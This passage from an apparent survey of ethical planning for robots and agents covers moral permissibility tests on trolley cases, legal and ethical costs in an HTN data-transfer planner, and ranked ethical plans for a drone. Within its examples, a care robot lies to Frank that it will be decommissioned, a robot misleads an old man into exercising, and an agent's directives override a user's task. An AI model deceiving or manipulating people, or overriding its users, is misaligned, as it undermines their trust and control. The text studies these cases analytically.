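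## Numbers for the moral value of actions (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019 and 2020)

The norms in DIARC forbid or require something outright. Lindner and colleagues at the University of Freiburg instead gave a planner a number for every action and every fact, and defined six tests that use these numbers to decide whether a finished plan is morally permissible. HERA, an earlier software library from Freiburg, had done the same for single actions. They presented the work at a conference in 2019 and published a journal version, *Evaluation of the Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, in 2020.

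### One function for actions and facts

The planning problems are classical ones with two extensions. A variable can have more than two values, so a fact is a pair such as *lever = left*. Some events, such as a tram moving along its track, happen on their own at fixed times, though their effects can depend on what the agent has done. The agent can always choose the empty action, which changes nothing.

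A single function holds all the moral information:

*u* : *A* ∪ *F* → ℝ

Here *A* is the set of actions the agent can choose, *F* is the set of facts and ℝ is the set of real numbers. An action or fact is bad if its number is below zero, indifferent at zero and good above zero. The value of a state *s* is the sum over the facts in it:

*u*(*s*) = Σ *u*(*f*), for all facts *f* in *s*

The planner doesn't derive an action's number from the numbers for its effects. A modeller who wants every action with bad effects to count as bad has to set the numbers that way by hand.

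An action's number can be any real number, but the six tests use only its sign. No test adds it to anything, so *u(push)* = −1 and *u(push)* = −1000 lead to the same verdicts, and a good action does not count in a plan's favour. In practice, an action is labelled either "bad" or "not bad", and the size of the number matters only for facts.

### Six tests of a plan

Take a plan with the actions *a*₀, …, *a*ₙ₋₁ that ends in the state *s*ₙ.

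The *deontological* test permits the plan if *u*(*a*ᵢ) ≥ 0 for every action in it. Nothing else matters.

The *utilitarian* test permits a plan if *u*(*s*ₙ) ≥ *u*(*s′*) for every state *s′* that the agent could have reached, including states in which the user's goal fails. A robot told to make tea could therefore fail the test because it could have done something more valuable, even if there was no better way to make tea.

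A plan passes the *do-no-harm* test if every bad fact in the final state *s*ₙ would still hold no matter which of its actions the agent had skipped. If skipping one action makes a later one impossible, the calculation leaves out the later one too.

Comparing the plan with doing nothing would not be enough. Suppose a robot relieves a patient's pain and then brings it back. The patient ends up no worse off than at the start, but the plan fails the test because the pain would be gone if the robot had skipped only the second step. Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb would allow the plan, because the patient was already in pain at the start.

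A plan passes the stricter *Asimovian* test only if every bad fact in *s*ₙ would also be true at the end of every other plan. Doing nothing always passes the do-no-harm test, but it fails the Asimovian one whenever the agent could have prevented a harm. Any plan that passes the Asimovian test also passes the do-no-harm test, since a plan with some steps left out is one of the alternatives. The Asimovian test applies to each harm separately, so if an agent can save either of two people but not both, no plan passes.

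The *do-no-instrumental-harm* test permits harm as a side effect. It rejects a plan only if a bad fact in *s*ₙ is a means to some part of the goal.

Finally, the *double effect* test formalises a doctrine that goes back to Thomas Aquinas. It has five conditions:

1. The plan passes the deontological test.
2. At least one fact in the goal is good.
3. No fact in the goal is bad.
4. The plan passes the do-no-instrumental-harm test.
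5. *u*(*s*ₙ) > 0, so the final state contains more good than bad.

The planner's goal represents what the agent intends. The final state only has to be good on balance, whereas the utilitarian test requires the best reachable state.

### Pulling a lever and pushing a man

Lindner and colleagues apply the tests to two well-known thought experiments. In the first, a runaway tram is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In the second, the only way to save the five is to push a big man off a footbridge so that his body stops the tram. Many people accept pulling the lever and reject pushing the man, although in both cases one person dies and five live.

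In the lever model, the action *pull* only moves the lever, and *u(pull)* = 0. The tram moves by itself. At time 1 it enters the left or the right track, depending on the lever, and at time 2 it kills whoever is on that track. The lever starts on the right, where the five are, so the agent has to pull it at time 0 to save them.

In the footbridge model, the action *push* is possible only if the man is on the bridge. It leaves him dead on the track, and its value is *u(push)* = −1. At time 1, the tram kills the five people if the man is still on the bridge.

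In both models, the man being alive has a value of 1 and his being dead −1, while the five being alive has a total value of 5 and their being dead −5. The final state therefore has a value of −1 + 5 = 4 if the agent acts and 1 − 5 = −4 if it does nothing.

| Test | Numbers it uses | Pulling the lever | Pushing the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Actions | Permissible, as *u(pull)* = 0 | Impermissible, as *u(push)* = −1 |
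| Utilitarian | Facts | Permissible, as 4 is better than −4 | Permissible, as 4 is better than −4 |
| Do-no-harm | Facts | Impermissible, as the man would live if the agent skipped the pull | Impermissible, as the man would live if the agent skipped the push |
| Asimovian | Facts | Impermissible, as doing nothing would spare the man | Impermissible, as doing nothing would spare the man |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Facts | Permissible, as his death does not help to save the five | Impermissible, as the five would die without his death on the track |
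| Double effect | Both | Permissible, as the plan meets all five conditions | Impermissible, as pushing is bad and the death is a means |

Doing nothing also fails the Asimovian test, because the agent could have saved the five. So no plan passes the test in either story.

The push and the pull differ only in the −1 assigned to *push* and in the role the man's death plays in saving the others. The tests that use neither difference give both actions the same verdict.

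The modeller also chooses to assign zero to *pull*. Lindner and Möllney (2019), in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, note that many textbooks take deontology to forbid pulling the lever. A negative number on *pull* would produce that verdict. They consider it justified if the modeller thinks that pulling the lever and causing the man's death are the same act. So the verdict depends on how the modeller conceives of the situation as well as on the principle.

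### When harm is a means to an end

To apply the instrumental-harm test, a planner needs a definition of "means". *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) bases its definition on the order of steps. One fact is a means to another if the first is a precondition of some action and a later action brings about the second. The paper's version of double effect also starts from a given ranking of actions as forbidden, neutral or obligatory.

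Lindner and colleagues illustrate the problem with the older definition using a robot that serves tea. The robot announces tea, which makes Bob and Alice want some, then serves Bob and then Alice. Under the older definition, Bob's wish for tea is a means to Alice's having tea, because his wish is a precondition of serving him and Alice is served later. But Alice would have got her tea even if Bob hadn't wanted any.

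They use a counterfactual test, rather than the order of steps, to decide whether a fact is a means to a goal. They delete the fact from the effects of the action that produces it, leave everything else in place, and run the plan again. If the goal now fails, the fact was a means to it. Without Bob's wish, Alice still gets her tea but Bob doesn't get his, so the wish is a means only to Bob's tea.

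In the footbridge model, deleting the man's death from the effects of *push* leaves him standing on the bridge, and the tram kills the five, so his death is a means of saving them. In the lever model, the five survive whether or not the tram kills the man on the side track, so his death is a side effect.

Testing whether a fact is needed is more complicated when a plan produces that fact more than once. Suppose the goal is to make an object visible, and the plan both switches on a lamp and lights a candle, each of which makes the room bright. If "the room is bright" is deleted from the effects of only one action, the plan still reaches the goal because the other action lights the room. The plan fails only when the fact is deleted from both, which shows that the brightness was needed.

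Lindner and colleagues count a fact as a means if deleting *some* selection of its occurrences makes the goal fail. Testing only the deletion of every occurrence could miss a means. Suppose a plan presses a toggle switch twice, which turns a light on and off again. The light still ends up off if both presses are deleted, which would suggest that they made no difference, but it ends up on if only one is deleted. If *k* actions in the plan produce the fact, there are 2ᵏ − 1 selections to consider.

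Lindner and colleagues construct a plan that causes no avoidable harm but still uses harm as a means. An action in the plan causes a harm and also changes a second, neutral fact. A later event achieves the goal only if the harm and the neutral fact are both present or both absent, and it causes the harm regardless. Skipping the action would not prevent the harm, so the plan passes the do-no-harm test. But if the action had changed only the neutral fact, the plan would not have achieved the goal, so the harm counts as a means.

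Considering all selections solves the problem of several sufficient causes only within the agent's own plan. Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, describe two factories that discharge waste into a lake. Either discharge alone would leave a village without drinking water. If both factories start up, neither discharge is necessary for the harm, so a test of what would have happened without each one finds no cause. The do-no-harm test has the same problem if the model treats the other factory as an event outside the agent's control, because each factory's planner can correctly calculate that the village would have lost its water anyway.

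Sarmiento and colleagues use a different test, from the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. If both factories start at once, both are causes, but if one starts hours earlier and has already spoiled the water, only that one is a cause.

### What the tests cost to compute

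The deontological test needs one look-up per action, so it takes time proportional to the length of the plan. The do-no-harm, do-no-instrumental-harm and double effect tests are *co-NP-complete*, which means that a single counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always avoids a search through exponentially many candidates. One bad fact and one set of skipped actions that prevents it are enough to show that a plan fails the do-no-harm test, but a program may have to try every set to show that the plan passes. The proof uses the fact that the agent can perform or skip each action, much as each variable in a logical formula can be true or false. Lindner and colleagues build plans in which the harm is avoidable exactly when a given formula has a solution, and deciding whether a formula has a solution is a standard hard problem.

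The utilitarian and Asimovian tests are *PSPACE-complete*, which makes them as hard as planning itself. The hardness proof for the utilitarian test adds two new facts to an arbitrary planning problem, each worth 1, and makes everything else worth 0. One new action makes the first fact true at any time. Another makes the second fact true, but only once the original goal holds. The plan that consists of the first new action alone ends in a state worth 1. This is the best possible value exactly when the original problem has no solution, because a solution would let the agent reach a state worth 2. Deciding whether this one-step plan passes the test therefore also decides whether the original problem has a solution.

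These are worst cases, but the do-no-harm test can also be slow on small problems. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) built the test into a planner and tried it on Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing crates around a grid. Benninger added a cat that the player can run over, and a train that crashes if a crate is on the tracks. On one map, an ordinary planner took a few milliseconds to find a 5-step plan that killed the cat. The harmless plan had 22 steps, which gives 2²² = 4,194,304 choices of which steps to skip.

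Three of the five versions of the moral planner still found this plan in under a second, because a final state without bad facts needs no further checking. The other two ran out of time after an hour. Benninger then added an early train crash that the player could not prevent. Almost every state now contained a bad fact, so the planner had to work out whether the player was to blame for it. Two versions finished in 12 to 14 minutes, and the other three did not finish within an hour.

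In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) enforce the deontological test by removing every bad action from the planner's list before the search begins. Any plan the planner then finds is permissible and needs no checking afterwards. This saving in computation is the main technical argument for putting moral labels on actions.

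Krarup and colleagues also simplify the do-no-harm test. In their version, a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan lists it as an effect. A planner can enforce this with a few extra facts that record what the agent has produced. But the simplified test works only if the modeller writes the harm directly into the action, as Krarup and colleagues do by listing the one person's death as an effect of *pull*. In the 2019 model, where the tram kills the person, the agent would not count as causing the death under this test.

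### Splitting the push

The verdict on the push depends on a number that the modeller made up, and also on the modeller's decision to treat the push as a single action. The argument that follows is an inference from the definitions, not a result that Lindner and colleagues report. Suppose the tram arrives two steps later and the model has three smaller actions in place of *push*:

```
stand-behind   effect  robot is behind the man                  u = 0
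raise-hands    effect  robot's hands are against his back       u = 0
extend-arms    effect  if the man is on the bridge and the
                       robot's hands are against his back:
                       he is dead on the track                  u = 0
```

None of the three actions looks bad in itself, since a robot routinely stands behind people, raises its hands and extends its arms. The plan that performs all three passes the deontological test, although the man still dies.

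The modeller could mark *extend-arms* as bad, but then the robot could never reach for a cup. The split arises in practice because a robot has to carry out a push as a series of movements, and somebody has to decide what level of detail the planner works at.

A natural reply is that the deontological test was never meant to be used alone. The man is still dead in the final state, with a value of −1, and he would have lived if the robot had skipped *extend-arms*, so the plan fails the do-no-harm test. His death stops the tram, so the plan also fails the do-no-instrumental-harm test and, with it, double effect. The reply is right for a harm this visible, but it replaces a test that needs little computation with tests that need more, and these also depend on how the modeller divides up the world.

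One such choice is the footbridge model's use of a single fact for "dead on the track". A modeller could instead use two facts, a neutral one for the man's position and a bad one for his death, and have the tram kill him when it hits him. His body would then stop the tram, and his death would be a side effect, because the five would survive even if he lived. If the action is also neutral, the push gets the same result as the pull on all six tests. The lever model already works this way, since the agent only moves the lever and the tram causes the death. The two published models therefore differ in how directly the action leads to the death, as well as in the −1.

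Sarmiento and colleagues criticise models that make death an immediate effect of pulling the lever. Such models make the pull resemble shooting a person, which they regard as an artefact of the formalisation. They recommend that the action affect only the trolley's movement, and that a separate account of causation connect the action to the deaths. Their advice would lead to the version of the footbridge case with two facts.

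Benninger found that dividing up the actions differently can also reverse a do-no-harm verdict. In one puzzle, a crate stands on the railway tracks from the start. The player walks two squares to the right and pushes a second crate up to its goal, and then a train hits the first crate. If the player had skipped the first step, the same push would have moved the first crate and prevented the crash. The plan fails because doing less would have avoided the crash.

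This holds only if the model has a general action "move right". The planner Benninger used has a separate action for each pair of squares, such as "move from the second square to the third". A player who is still on the first square cannot perform that action, so the calculation skips it and then the push. The crash happens in every variant, and the plan passes. Benninger regards this as an error, but one could defend it, since a player who had done nothing would have seen the same crash.

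The reply is weakest for wrongs that produce no fact with a negative value. Suppose a robot gets an old man to exercise by lying to him, and the only facts with a value are whether he is healthy or not. If *lie* is labelled as bad, the plan fails the deontological test. But if the robot instead makes two true but misleading statements, each labelled as neutral, the final state contains a healthy man and nothing bad, so the plan passes every test. The modeller can add the fact "he has been deceived" with a negative value, but only if they anticipate the need for it.

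Some later planners drop the labels on actions. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) expresses values as conditions on the whole history of a plan, in a logic with terms such as "always" and "until". A condition such as "the man is always alive" fails if the robot pushes him to his death, whether in one step or in three. Harm that the plan later repairs can also violate such a condition. The conditions can refer only to facts, so anyone who objects to an action itself has to add a fact recording that it was performed, much as DIARC does.

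Grandi and colleagues also do not add values up. They rank values in levels, and a lower level matters only when the higher levels do not favor one of two plans. If not killing ranks above leaving doors closed, then no number of closed doors can make up for killing someone. The designer also chooses a level for the agent's own goals. Grandi and colleagues call this setting the agent's degree of morality and suggest limiting it, so that a robot's goal cannot rank above its safety values. For actions with uncertain outcomes, *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) likewise attaches moral worth to states and combines it with the probabilities of possible outcomes.

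### Explaining a verdict to users

Short explanations such as *Bad(lying)* come from a method by Lindner and Möllney, which extracts the reasons for a verdict from the logical formula behind it. A *sufficient* reason is a minimal set of conditions that guarantees the verdict. A *necessary* reason is one without which the verdict would have been different. If a plan contains two bad actions, the badness of either is sufficient to make the plan impermissible. It helps to name both, because a user who removes only one still has an impermissible plan. Finding such reasons takes very little computation under the deontological test. Under double effect, Lindner and Möllney's program needed several minutes on a desktop computer, even for a simple trolley case.

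*Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* applies the method to an example based on the film *Robot & Frank*. A care robot wants Frank, an elderly man who has grown fond of it, to exercise. It can beg him, or it can lie that its owners will decommission it if it fails to keep him healthy. The modeller has marked lying as bad and begging as neutral. A moderator who sees the plan with the lie can ask why the robot doesn't beg instead. The system changes the planning problem to require begging instead of lying, has the planner solve it again, and tests both plans. It reports that the original plan is impermissible because lying to Frank is bad, and that the alternative is permissible because begging him is not bad.

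In the 2022 version, the user also picks the ethical principle for the comparison. If no plan can satisfy both the user's suggestion and the principle, the system drops the principle so that it can still produce the suggested plan and explain what is wrong with it. The user can also ask about other actions and principles, but the system takes the numbers in the model as given, so it can only explain why lying is bad by reporting that the model assigns it a negative number.

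Lindner and Möllney see a related problem in the philosopher Michael Stocker's example of someone who visits a friend in hospital. Under the deontological principle, "I visit you, because visiting is not bad" would be a true explanation, but it would be strange to say to a friend. The right reason would be that the visitor cares about the friend, and none of these principles can provide that reason.

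Krarup and colleagues tested whether such explanations help people understand a robot. They recruited 300 participants online and analysed the answers of 245, leaving out anyone who took less than 3 or more than 30 minutes. Each participant read the robot's verdict on pulling the lever, with an explanation based on the deontological, utilitarian or do-no-harm principle. Three of the six versions also described the alternative of not pulling. Participants then predicted the same robot's verdict on pushing the man off the footbridge.

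Participants who had read the utilitarian explanation were more inclined to expect the robot to approve of pushing than those who had read either of the other explanations. The utilitarian and the deontological robot had both permitted pulling the lever, so participants must have used the robot's reasons, not just its verdict. Describing the alternative made no statistically significant difference. Every group received some explanation, so the study can't show how well people would have predicted without one.

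Participants learned from the deontological explanation only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would object to pushing a man to his death, they had to assume that it classed this action as inherently bad, presumably because they thought so themselves. Their predictions would have been wrong for a robot with *u(push)* = 0, which could have given the same explanation for pulling the lever.

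## Law as precondition and ethics as cost in a hierarchical planner (Hayashi, Satoh and colleagues, 2022 to 2025)

In the tests of Lindner and colleagues, an action marked −1000 is no worse than one marked −1. In *Towards Legally and Ethically Correct Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer* (2022), Hayashi and Satoh made the size of the number matter by using action costs, which many planners already have. They represent a legal norm as a precondition, so the planner cannot use an illegal action, and an ethical norm as an extra cost, so the planner avoids an unethical action as long as another plan is cheaper. Hayashi and Satoh note that ethical norms could also be expressed as preconditions that a plan may break if necessary, but many planners don't support these, while costs are easy to add.

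They applied the design to moving personal data between servers in different countries that belong to different companies. The example comes from *A Compliance Mechanism for Planning in Privacy Domain Using Policies* by Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2021). Their planner produced complete plans, and a separate program checked these against the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. That system could not revise a plan during execution. Hayashi and Satoh wanted this ability because the information that determines whether a transfer is legal may be spread across the servers, so the agent may learn it only while carrying out the plan. They therefore used an *online* HTN planner, which keeps revising its plan during execution.

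### Seven servers and three actions

The case study in Hayashi and Satoh, *Online HTN Planning for Data Transfer and Utilization* (2023), has seven servers, called nodes. Nodes 1 and 6 are in country X and the rest are in country Y. Company B owns nodes 6 and 7, and company A owns the rest. Node 2 has a database about people's habits, and node 4 has a program that can analyse such data for marketing. The agent must deliver the results of a marketing analysis to node 5.

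In simplified form, the plan library looks like this:

```
action  getDataFromDB(data, node)
  pre     node has a database containing data
  effect  data is at node

action  transfer(data, from, to)
  pre     data is at from; a line connects from and to;
          data may enter the country of to;
          the owner of to may receive data
  effect  data is at to, and no longer at from

action  analyze(data, node, purpose)
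  pre     data is at node; node can analyse data for purpose;
          the law allows this purpose for data
  effect  results are at node; data is no longer at node

task    multiStepTransfer(data, from, to)
method  if data is already at to
        do  nothing
method  if a line connects from and next
        do  transfer(data, from, next);
            multiStepTransfer(data, next, to)

task    deliverAnalytics(data, from, to, purpose)
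method  do  getDataFromDB(data, from);
            multiStepTransfer(data, from, middle);
            analyze(data, middle, purpose);
            multiStepTransfer(results, middle, to)
```

The second method for *multiStepTransfer* contains the same task again, so the planner can chain as many transfers as a route needs. The legal norms are the preconditions about countries, owners and purposes. Every action costs 1, except transfers on the two slow lines (between nodes 2 and 3 and between nodes 3 and 5), which cost 2.

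### Two checks and two detours

At the start, the planner's database lists every country, company and purpose as allowed. The first plan fetches the data, sends it from node 2 through node 1 to node 4, analyses it there, and sends the results through node 7 to node 5. Its total cost is 6. The plan breaks a legal norm and an ethical one, but the planner doesn't have that information yet.

Once the agent has fetched the data, a legal checker reports that habit data is not allowed to enter country X, where node 1 is. The planner deletes the matching permission, which makes the precondition of the next transfer false. The planner has recorded which changeable facts each plan depends on, so it can drop the plans that relied on this permission and choose the remaining plan with the lowest cost, which sends the data through node 3.

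The agent analyses the data at node 4 and is about to send the results to node 7. An ethical checker reports that giving them to company B would be legal but unethical. The planner raises the cost of this transfer from 1 to 10 and sorts its plans again.

| Check | Route the planner gives up | Its cost | Route the planner takes | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, at node 2 | 2 → 1 → 4 | 2, but now impossible | 2 → 3 → 4 | 3 |
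| Ethical, at node 4 | 4 → 7 → 5 | 11, up from 2 | 4 → 3 → 5 | 3 |

Hayashi and Satoh assumed the verdicts of both checkers in their example. In 2022 they had designed a connection to external checkers but not yet built it. In five timed runs on an ordinary PC, the planner took an average of 0.003 seconds to make the first plan, 0.006 seconds to replan after the legal check and 0.003 seconds to replan after the ethical check. The runs covered one task on one small network, and Hayashi and Satoh left larger networks for later work.

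Because the checks come just before each action, the planner can look ahead only with the norms it already has, and so loses some of its advantage over a BDI agent. If no legal route led out of node 4, the agent would discover this only after it had moved people's data there and analysed it. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *R-HTN*, compare two ways of responding to such a discovery. They give online HTN agents built-in directives that can override a user's task. One agent stops when it finds that it is violating a directive, and the other adapts.

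### When the search finds the cheapest plan

An ethical cost works as intended only if the planner reliably finds the lowest-cost plan. The planner uses *best-first search*. It keeps a list of unfinished plans sorted by cost, takes the lowest-cost one, and replaces its first compound task with subtasks. It repeats this until the lowest-cost plan on the list consists only of actions.

Compound tasks need costs because the cost of an unfinished plan includes any that the planner hasn't broken down yet. The first finished plan is certain to have the lowest cost if no compound task costs more than the actions that will replace it. If a designer gave a compound task a cost of 20 when its actions cost only 3, the planner would set aside every plan containing that task and might return one that costs 11. To avoid this, Hayashi and Satoh set the cost of both compound tasks to 1. Adding ethical costs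 to actions cannot violate the condition, because it only raises the total cost of the actions that replace a compound task.

The published costs break it in one place. When the data has already arrived, *multiStepTransfer* needs no action but still costs 1. This causes no problem in the case study because every route ends with the same empty step, so the cost of every route is too high by the same amount.

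### What a cost of 10 implies

According to Hayashi and Satoh, the planner will use the route through company B only if there are no other options, but the costs don't guarantee this. If the two routes in the table were the only ones, the planner would choose company B as soon as the ethical detour cost more than 11. This would happen if the line between nodes 3 and 5 became so slow that the designer raised its cost from 2 to 11. The detour would then cost 12, but it would still be open.

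The planner makes this choice because it measures slowness and wrongness on the same scale. A slow line adds 1 to the cost of a transfer and the ethical objection adds 9, so giving the results to company B counts as much as using nine slow lines. Hayashi and Satoh don't explain why that transfer should have a cost of 10. They call the approach utilitarian, and it does allow trade-offs. But a utilitarian would want to know how much the transfer harms the people whose habits are in the data, and the example doesn't include an estimate of that harm.

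A designer could make company B a true last resort by choosing a much larger surcharge. A route that visits each of the seven servers at most once has at most six transfers, each costing at most 2, so a surcharge of 100 would be more than enough. But then no delay, however long, could justify even a trivial breach of an ethical guideline.

When only a very unethical option is left, Hayashi and Satoh allow the agent to stop if the action's cost is too high, which they take to mean that the action is too unethical. If the limit were 9, the agent would never send the results to node 7, even if it then had to abandon the task. The limit adds a hard constraint to the soft one. Hayashi and Satoh don't propose a value for it, and it would also stop the agent from making a harmless transfer over an extremely slow line.

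Another problem is that the cost of 10 applies only to one action with particular arguments, the transfer of the marketing results from node 4 to node 7. It applies whichever method the transfer belongs to, but not to any other transfer to company B. The published list of connections contains a third route from node 4 to node 5, which Hayashi and Satoh don't discuss. It runs through nodes 1, 6 and 7 and has a cost of only 4, although company B owns two of those nodes. The planner would also treat this route as legal, because the ban on country X covers the habit data but not the results of the analysis.

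The planner therefore chooses the ethical detour by a margin of just 1. If the line between nodes 3 and 5 cost 4 instead of 2, the detour would cost 5, and the agent would send the results to node 1 in country X. The ethical checker would presumably then report that the next transfer, to node 6, also gives them to company B. The planner would raise the cost of that transfer too, and the agent would send the results back the way they came. A rule covering every transfer of these results to company B's servers would prevent the pointless trip. The planner's language allows such rules, since the costs for the slow lines already apply to any data.

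Arguments can also carry some information about purpose. The analysis results are labelled as marketing results, so the surcharge would not apply to results produced for another purpose. The habit data has no such label, and the *transfer* action in the case study doesn't specify a purpose, although it did in the 2021 system of Taheri and colleagues.

### Moving the norms out of the planner

Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance*, moved legal and ethical norms out of the planner and into separate modules. They reasoned that planning, law and ethics each need specialised knowledge, which different specialists should develop. *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025), by Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues, adds that norms differ from country to country, so the modules may have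 to run on different servers.

In this architecture, the planner finds the lowest-cost plan and sends it to the legal checker, which passes or rejects it. The planner then sends the plan with the next lowest cost, and so on, until it has a set number of legal plans or runs out of candidates. The ethical checker picks the best of the legal plans, and the agent starts to execute it. If the situation changes, the agent repeats the process.

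The legal checker examines each action separately and passes a plan only if every action is legal. In the 2023 version, it first checks whether the data is personal and whether the GDPR applies. If both are true, a transfer needs an acceptable destination and the person's consent to a transfer for that purpose. Any other action needs only consent. Legal norms are therefore still hard constraints, although the planner's own library no longer contains them.

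A plan can be legal and still rank low ethically. Mitsikas, Schäfermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Component Interoperation and Execution for Norm-Based Real-time Compliance*, give the example of non-personal data. The GDPR permits a company to send it outside the EU, but they consider it ethically preferable to keep it in a country with strong data protection laws.

### Ranking whole plans

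The ethical checker doesn't use costs. It relies on a model from Taheri, Bourgne and Ganascia (2023), *Modelling Integration of Responsible AI Values for Ethical Decision Making*, who argue that putting numbers on goodness can bring arbitrary quantities into a decision and bias it. Their model only ranks the options, from best to worst, on each of several criteria. The 2025 version has six, in this order:

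1. Technical safety: how secure the servers are.
2. Data sensitivity: how many sensitive categories of data the plan uses.
3. Bias: how biased the processing is against particular groups.
4. Efficiency: how busy the servers are.
5. Regulatory safety: whether the data stays in the EU.
6. Data parsimony: how much data the plan uses in total.

As with the ranked values of Grandi and colleagues, a criterion counts only if the plans are equal on all the criteria above it. The workshop version, in VECOMP 2024's *Proceedings of AICOM track* (2024), justifies including efficiency in an ethical ranking because less busy servers make the system faster and its users more satisfied. Speed and ethics are still on the same list, but no gain in speed can make up for a less secure server. The planner still has its own costs, and a cost of 10 now marks a busy server.

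In one test scenario, the agent has to deliver recommendations based on a user's data from node 4 to node 5. It can send them through node 3, which is in the EU and has medium security, or through node 7, which is outside the EU and has high security. The checker picks node 7 because technical safety comes first in its order of priorities. When the security of node 7 later drops to low, the checker switches to node 3. If regulatory safety had come first, it would have picked node 3 from the beginning.

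Designers can also rank several criteria equally, in which case a vote among the criteria decides. The 2023 version gives an example with six equal criteria on a job recommendation site. The site can choose between two data sets, two ways of processing them, and two intermediate servers on both the outward and the return journey, which makes 2⁴ = 16 plans. The user has not consented to the use of one data set for recommendations, so the legal checker rejects the eight plans that use it.

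The ethical checker compares the other eight plans in pairs, using a voting rule called *Copeland's method*. A plan beats another if it is better on more criteria, and it gets one point for each win and half a point for each tie. Plan 1 uses the less biased processing and goes through node 1 in both directions. Plan 4 uses the same processing but goes through node 2, which is less busy but less secure and outside the EU. Plan 1 is better on security and region, plan 4 is better on efficiency, and they tie on the other three criteria. Plan 1 therefore wins by two criteria to one, and it also wins its six other comparisons.

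This method avoids arbitrary weights for the criteria, but dividing one concern into two criteria gives it two votes, which has much the same effect as weighting it. In this example, security and region rank the eight plans identically. If the designer had treated them as one criterion, plans 1 and 4 would tie at one vote each, and plans 1 to 4 would tie for first place on points, recalculated from the published rankings.

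A ranking also has no minimum standard. The checker picks the best of the plans it receives without classifying any of them as right or wrong, which Hayashi and colleagues call a relativist view. If only one legal plan exists, the agent will carry it out, however badly it does on all six criteria. The earlier design could stop an action whose cost exceeded a limit.

Combining a strict legal filter with a ranking can also have the perverse result that a company processes more sensitive data after a user withdraws permission for an ordinary item. In another of the 2025 scenarios, the agent has loaded five items of a user's data, one of which is sensitive. The user then forbids the company to take one of the other items out of the EU. The planner switches to a different set of three items, two of which the published table marks as sensitive.

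### Exchanging facts between the modules

The checkers need up-to-date facts about the servers, the data and people's permissions. Hayashi and colleagues compared three ways of providing them. In *default mode*, only the planner stores the facts. The checkers query it whenever they need one, and they recheck the plans after every action. In *all-subscription mode*, each checker keeps a copy of all the facts. In *subscription mode*, a checker copies only the facts that affect its norms, and after a successful action the agent calls the checkers again only if one of those facts has changed.

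They ran eight scenarios in each mode on a laptop. The table gives the number of interactions between the modules and the computing time for the simplest and the slowest scenarios, along with the averages.

| Scenario | Default | All-subscription | Subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 16,916; 1.4 s | 84; 1.4 s | 25; 0.5 s |
| The user withdraws two permissions, one after the other | 92,655; 86.0 s | 337; 86.0 s | 73; 49.7 s |
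| Average, compared with default | – | 0.37% of the interactions; same time | 0.13% of the interactions; 48% of the time |

All the modules ran on the same computer, so the times include almost no communication delay. Over a network, tens of thousands of queries would add a long delay. Mitsikas and colleagues turned the checkers of the 2023 system into web services, though they too ran everything on one laptop. Six scenarios took a total of 0.85 seconds with the original program and 1.50 seconds with the web services. The total rose to 6.44 seconds when the modules also translated their messages into a common format, which would let designers write each module in a different language. All three versions gave the same answers.

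Separating the modules also increases computing time. A planner without legal knowledge may propose one illegal plan after another, and the legal checker has to reject each of them. This probably contributes to the 86 seconds in the slowest scenario. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by removing bad actions before the search, but those actions have to be identified in advance. In 2023, Hayashi and colleagues suggested giving the planner some of the norms back so that it stops proposing clearly illegal or unethical plans. The 2025 paper suggests calling the checkers during the search.

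Cost also still affects the ethical choice, because the planner produces the cheapest plans first and stopped at 16 or fewer in the experiments. If a route over more secure servers were the seventeenth cheapest, perhaps because those servers were busy, the ethical checker would never receive it, even though security is its first criterion. Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that the planner selects plans only by cost, and suggest sending more plans and choosing them from several points of view.

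## Agents that choose among ready-made plans by their ethical annotations

The ethical checker of Hayashi and colleagues ranks plans that an HTN planner has just generated. A designer can also attach ethical judgements to the ready-made plans of a BDI agent and have the agent choose among them by comparing those judgements. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built such an agent to control an unmanned aircraft and proved that it picks the available plan it believes to be most ethical. Their earlier paper, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, describes a first version of the agent and contains the flight scenarios below.

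### Ranked principles

An ethical principle in this system has the form *Eφ*, where *φ* is a statement such as "no person comes to harm". *Eφ* means that the agent considers it unethical to cause or allow *φ* to be false. An *ethical policy* is a set of principles ordered by severity. In the main example, harming people is worst, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft itself and damaging property. The principles are soft constraints, so the agent may break one if every other available plan is at least as bad.

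The aircraft can't apply such general principles directly. Moving ten metres to the left may endanger people when it is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designer therefore writes concrete entries for each context, which here means each phase of flight:

*E*(context, outcome, rank)

For example, *E*(line-up, collision with people, 3) gives a collision with people rank 3 while the aircraft is lining up for take-off. A higher rank means a more serious outcome. A separate annotation on each plan connects these outcomes to actions by listing the ones that the plan risks.

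The agent's ordinary plans need no annotations. Dennis and colleagues assume these plans are ethical because they follow the Rules of the Air, which pilots must obey. The agent uses the policy only when no ordinary plan applies or those that apply have failed. It then sends its goal and the relevant outcomes to an outside planner, which returns new plans with annotations. It doesn't send the ranking, because the policy should sometimes stay private. The prototype had no real planner, so Dennis and colleagues wrote the new plans and their annotations by hand for each scenario.

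The agent compares two plans rank by rank, starting with the highest. It chooses the plan with fewer violations at the first rank where they differ, so a single violation outweighs any number of less serious ones.

### Brake failure on the runway

In one scenario, the aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A manned aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed onto the area to the right. The agent receives three plans:

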